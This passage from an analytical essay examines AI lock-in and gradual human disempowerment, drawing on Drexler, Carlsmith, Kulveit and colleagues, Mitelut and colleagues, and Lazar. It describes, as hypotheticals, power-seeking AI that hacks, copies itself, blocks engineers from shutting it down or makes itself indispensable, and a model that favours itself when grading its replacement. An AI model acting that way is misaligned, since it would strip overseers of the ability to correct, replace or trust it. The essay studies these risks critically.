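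Drexler has since acknowledged that language models weaken part of his case, because they put broad abilities into one system and so make general agents easier to build than he had thought. He now thinks such agents will probably be developed, but he still sees no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than many task-focused ones. The distinction between the two is less clear than it was in 2019. A coding agent that fixes one fault has a task with an end, but an agent told to keep a company's website running does not, and staying switched on would help it do the job.

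### When the users resist

Carlsmith worries more about systems that seek power because they would work against the people trying to stop them. His example of a system that doesn't seek power is an AI that runs an electricity grid for two towns, A and B. A flaw in its objectives makes it send electricity only to town A during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but he considers the system much less dangerous because it doesn't hack into more computers or prevent engineers from taking it off the grid.

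The residents may resist a correction even if the system does not. Suppose that over ten years a hospital and several food warehouses have moved to town A because its supply never fails. When engineers propose to correct the fault, the warehouse owners object to the cost, and the hospital warns, correctly, that patients will be at risk until it installs generators. The council of town A goes to court. The AI has done nothing to bring about this opposition.

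People who defend a service are easier to deal with than a machine that defends itself. They object openly, and others can persuade, compensate or outvote them. GPT-4o's defenders and the Pentagon staff who put off replacing Claude both lost in the end. But users have votes, lawyers and legitimate interests, and a government would hesitate to override a hospital but not a malfunctioning machine.

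It may also be hard to tell whether an AI service gained its influence on purpose. Carlsmith's list of what a power-seeking AI might do includes increasing human reliance on it, along with hacking and making copies of itself. But a useful service also increases reliance by working well, and from outside, an agent that deliberately made itself indispensable might look the same for years. One warning sign would be a system that increased reliance in ways that did not help its users, for example by steering staff away from writing down how they make decisions.

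Reliance on harmless AI services could also make a later, harmful system more dangerous. Carlsmith notes that a power-seeking AI might be better placed in an automated economy, because it could use infrastructure that no longer needs people to run it. If a power station still has a human crew, the crew could refuse to run it for the AI.

### Selection for services that are hard to leave

Services can become harder to leave over time without anyone intending it, because the ones that people leave easily lose their customers sooner. Suppose two AI services each gain 100 customers a month. The open service loses 5% of its customers every month and the sticky service loses 2%. If a service gains $g$ customers a month and loses a share $\ell$ of its $N$ customers, it stops growing when the gains equal the losses:

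$$g = \ell N \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N = \frac{g}{\ell}$$

The open service settles at 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000 customers and the sticky one at 100 ÷ 0.02 = 5,000. If both start with none, their numbers develop as follows:

| Time since launch | Open service | Sticky service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 919 | 1,076 |
| 2 years | 1,416 | 1,921 |
| 5 years | 1,908 | 3,512 |
| In the long run | 2,000 | 5,000 |

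The arithmetic is the same whether customers stay because the service is good or because leaving is hard. Suppose the services are equally good and 5% of each one's customers want to leave every month. Once the sticky service has 5,000 customers, 250 want to leave each month but only 100 do.

Lock-in can develop without anyone planning it. A programmer in a hurry might store customers' conversations in a format that no other service can read. If that service leads the market, competitors may copy its memory feature, including the format, without knowing which part of the design kept customers from leaving. Drexler describes a similar process in AI research, where training algorithms in effect compete for developers' approval, and developers keep, modify or discard them.

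Early luck makes no difference to this result, unlike in Arthur's model of competing technologies. Even if the open service began with 5,000 customers and the sticky one with none, the sticky service would overtake it in just under three years and eventually have 5,000 customers to the open service's 2,000.

But this kind of selection is slow. After a year the sticky service is only 17% ahead, and most of the leading models on the gateway OpenRouter drop out of its top ten within three months, so a better model would usually arrive before a slightly stickier one could dominate. The effect is more likely to matter for the companies behind the models, which last longer, and for the memories and permissions that customers build up with them.

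This build-up also depends on customers not foreseeing how hard it will be to leave. If they learned of the problem and the service that is harder to leave signed up only 40 new customers a month, it would settle at 2,000 customers, the same as its rival. Large firms with staff who ask about data export before signing a contract are probably better protected than individuals. Once a company notices which features keep people from leaving and builds more of them, it is seeking lock-in, even if the first such feature was an accident.

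### Institutions that stop needing people

So far the danger has come from people needing a service too much. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, are concerned with the dependence that runs the other way, and with what happens if institutions no longer need people. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
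2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they need people's labour and thinking in order to function.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thinking, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than people did.
5. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others, because economic power can shape laws, and laws can increase economic power.
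6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently, and might eventually struggle even to survive.

AI can gain influence without wanting power. Firms adopt it because their competitors do, and governments adopt it to keep up with other governments.

In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so firms largely produce what people want. Culture has also depended on people, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Such an ideology could last much longer if AI systems produced and spread it.

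Governments have needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that this need helped bring about public education and wider political rights. They contrast such governments with "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can be less attentive to their citizens. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and some of them may refuse an order. A government with automated security forces would not face such refusals.

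Emerson's formula, in which one side's power equals the other side's dependence, describes this change well. Suppose a government raises £800 billion a year from taxes on wages and household spending and £200 billion from taxes on company profits. A mass refusal to work or pay would threaten four fifths of its income. If AI companies' profits later supply £800 billion and households only £200 billion, the same refusal would threaten one fifth. The households that lost their wages may also live on government payments. Every citizen still has one vote, but the government now risks much less of its income by ignoring voters.

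Kulveit and colleagues respond to the objection that automation has usually made people richer and created new work. They reply that earlier machines took over only narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person has to decide what to calculate, whereas AI may be able to do both. In their simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks. This makes their argument hard to test, because rising wages in the next few years would fit both their account and a much more optimistic one.

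Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might find it hard to notice and stop this change, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion. General prosperity could also hide the change, since people might grow richer while their share of economic influence shrank. The paper uses the tobacco industry as an example of a business that shaped both policy and attitudes for decades. Many governments did eventually restrict smoking, so the example also shows that the public can win against a wealthy industry. But it is less reassuring if the rest of their argument is right, because those governments still needed healthy workers and taxpayers.

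Another objection is that institutions keep each other in check, so the state could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on the state for their income, which moves the problem from the economy to the government. Their warning is fair for payments that a government can cut in its next budget. People who owned shares in AI companies, or whose income had constitutional protection, would be less exposed, though they would still need courts and officials willing to uphold their rights.

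Drexler raises a stronger objection, to the claim that competition forces people to hand over control. He agrees that it does where speed is decisive, as in missile defence and financial trading. He sees little such pressure in strategy, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose among them quickly. He expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out. Kulveit and colleagues, however, expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to firms that don't.

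Oversight costs more when there are more decisions to review. An hour a week of a chief executive's time to choose between strategies costs the company almost nothing. A retailer that makes 10,000 pricing and purchasing decisions a day would need about 21 people working eight-hour days to review each one for a minute, and a competitor that skipped the review would save their wages.

So leaders may well keep their authority while the people below them lose theirs. This answers Drexler's concern about who sets strategy, but most people have never set it. Their influence comes from doing the work, and sometimes from refusing to do it or using their own judgement, as clerks, soldiers and buyers can. Carlsmith also expects pressure towards fuller automation as people become the slowest part of a process.

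Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this outcome. They propose watching for it with measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. These would be more informative than wages, which may rise for years whether or not it is happening.

### Assistants that do what people ask

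Many safety researchers aim for AI that does what its users intend. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that even this would reduce people's agency, which they define roughly as the capacity to control present and future goals. They point out that experience, culture and other people shape a person's intentions. An assistant that someone consults every day will shape them too.

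Suppose a student is considering five careers. She has a 24% chance of choosing medicine and a 19% chance of choosing each of the others. Every month she asks an assistant about the career that interests her most, and it gives honest, useful answers. As medicine becomes more familiar, a tenth of the remaining chance of each other career shifts to medicine every month. Her chance of choosing medicine is about 78% after a year and 94% after two. The assistant has done exactly what she asked, but her small initial preference has become a near certainty.

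It is harder to say whether she has lost anything. People have always narrowed their options to become good at something, and a student who still found five careers equally attractive at forty would not obviously be freer. She has lost something if she would have preferred law had she read as much about it, or if she can no longer change course. A good teacher might have sent her to a law office for a week, which an assistant that only answers her questions would not do.

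Mitelut and colleagues simulated people interacting with AI that was truthful, did not coerce anyone and followed their intentions. They report that AI able to affect people's values could change their goals drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They suggest hard limits on AI's influence over values as a possible remedy. The simulated people were simple learning programs, so the result shows that such drift can occur in principle but is weak evidence of how strong it would be in real people.

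They anticipate the objection that an instruction such as "cure cancer" already implies that the AI should not take away people's control over their lives. They reply that designers should make preserving people's agency a separate goal, equal in rank to usefulness, because if a system only tries to satisfy people's intentions, the easiest way to do so may be to change those intentions. They admit that estimating the future agency of many people would take a lot of computation.

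Mitelut and colleagues argue that AI systems, not people, must increasingly judge whether an interaction preserves agency, because people can feel in control when they are not. They may be right that people misjudge this, since the Turkish pupils who learned less with a chatbot did not notice it either. But their remedy would make people depend on AI to tell them whether they are still free, which matters far more than homework.

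### Whose power it is

The philosopher Seth Lazar holds that power is ultimately exercised by agents. If so, when millions of people rely on a chatbot, the resulting power belongs to whoever can use it to affect them.

The provider often holds the power that comes from people's dependence on an AI service, as OpenAI did when it retired GPT-4o. But a provider has this power only while it can change or withdraw the service, which Anthropic could not do on the Pentagon's classified networks. An employer who requires staff to use an AI system has power over them that the provider may lack, and a government may have power over the provider, as in the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

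Lazar's view fits these cases well, as long as the agent doesn't always have to be the provider. It fits less well where no one could have acted differently without serious harm to themselves. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, each firm replaces its workers because the others are doing so, and a firm that stopped would lose its customers. Workers lose power, but it is hard to name anyone who has gained all of it. Similarly, drivers in a traffic jam lose control over when they arrive, and nobody else gains it. Mitelut and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe human agency declining even though the AI seeks no power.

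A customer can bargain with a single provider or leave it, and a legislature can regulate it. But when many firms are each responding to the others, bargaining with one achieves little, and only a rule that binds them all will help. A legislature that could make such a rule and chose not to has exercised power, so many of these cases still have an agent, consistent with Lazar's view. That view is also a useful check on companies that blame the market for choices they were free to make differently.

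### Whether AI lock-in is a new kind

Much of this could be ordinary lock-in on a larger scale. People relied on telephones and typewriters too, and suppliers used that reliance. AI services have some unusual features, though each has precedents.

One AI service can draft contracts, write software and advise patients, whereas a keyboard affects only typing. Someone whose work it takes over in one field may move to another and find it doing the work there too. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to acquire it, so dependence could begin before AI can do the job. They also expect opting out to become difficult if much of public discussion and entertainment passes through AI, similar to how people already need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

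Electricity is at least as general, however, and societies have depended on it for a century without obvious loss of freedom. The comparison is incomplete because electricity does not replace judgement, but it shows that people can live with very broad dependence when supply is reliable and well regulated. Generality even weakens lock-in to a single provider, because a rival's general model can take over many tasks with little special preparation.

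AI services also make decisions. The tax file applies rules that Congress and the tax agency wrote, but a model may judge whether an insurance claim looks suspicious even if no one has written a rule for it. Replacing an official with a model also removes someone who might have made an exception or refused an improper order.

People struggled to contest decisions made by bureaucracies and credit-scoring formulas long before language models existed, and officials with discretion can act from prejudice as well as mercy. A model can be easier to examine than an official, because an auditor can submit the same claim twice, changing only the claimant's name, and compare the answers. This test is of little use if the contract does not give the auditor access, or if the office no longer employs anyone who can recognise a bad decision.

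AI services also differ from QWERTY in that they are constantly updated. QWERTY has barely changed since the nineteenth century, so people who learn it know what they are committing to. A provider can change an AI service after a customer has built work around it, and the customer may not find out until something breaks. Still, businesses have for many years rented software that changes without their consent. Updating also prevents the harm that David feared from QWERTY, which was that people would be stuck with an inferior design, though GPT-4o's defenders would have preferred a product that never changed. Each update may also loosen lock-in, because a customer who has to retest everything anyway has less reason not to test a competitor.

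Unlike a typewriter, an AI service can take part in choosing its own replacement. A firm considering a new model may well ask its present one to compare the candidates, write the tests and mark the answers. Suppose the present model marks answers in its own style half a point too high on a ten-point scale. A rival whose answers are really 0.3 points better will then appear 0.2 points worse, and the firm will keep its present model, although nobody, including the model, was trying to bring that about.

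Human advisers have the same weakness. Computer departments have always had a say in whether to replace the systems they run, and consultants rarely advise clients to stop using consultants. The firm can also correct for the bias by having the rival mark the answers too. If the rival favours its own style by the same half point, it will put itself 0.8 points ahead. The average of the two results is then the true lead of 0.3. This is a simple version of the independent checking that Drexler recommends.

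The correction works because the two models are biased in opposite directions. If the firm asked whether its staff should take the work back, the models might share a bias, since both could undervalue answers that do not read like an AI's. The firm would then need a judge who can still do the work without AI.
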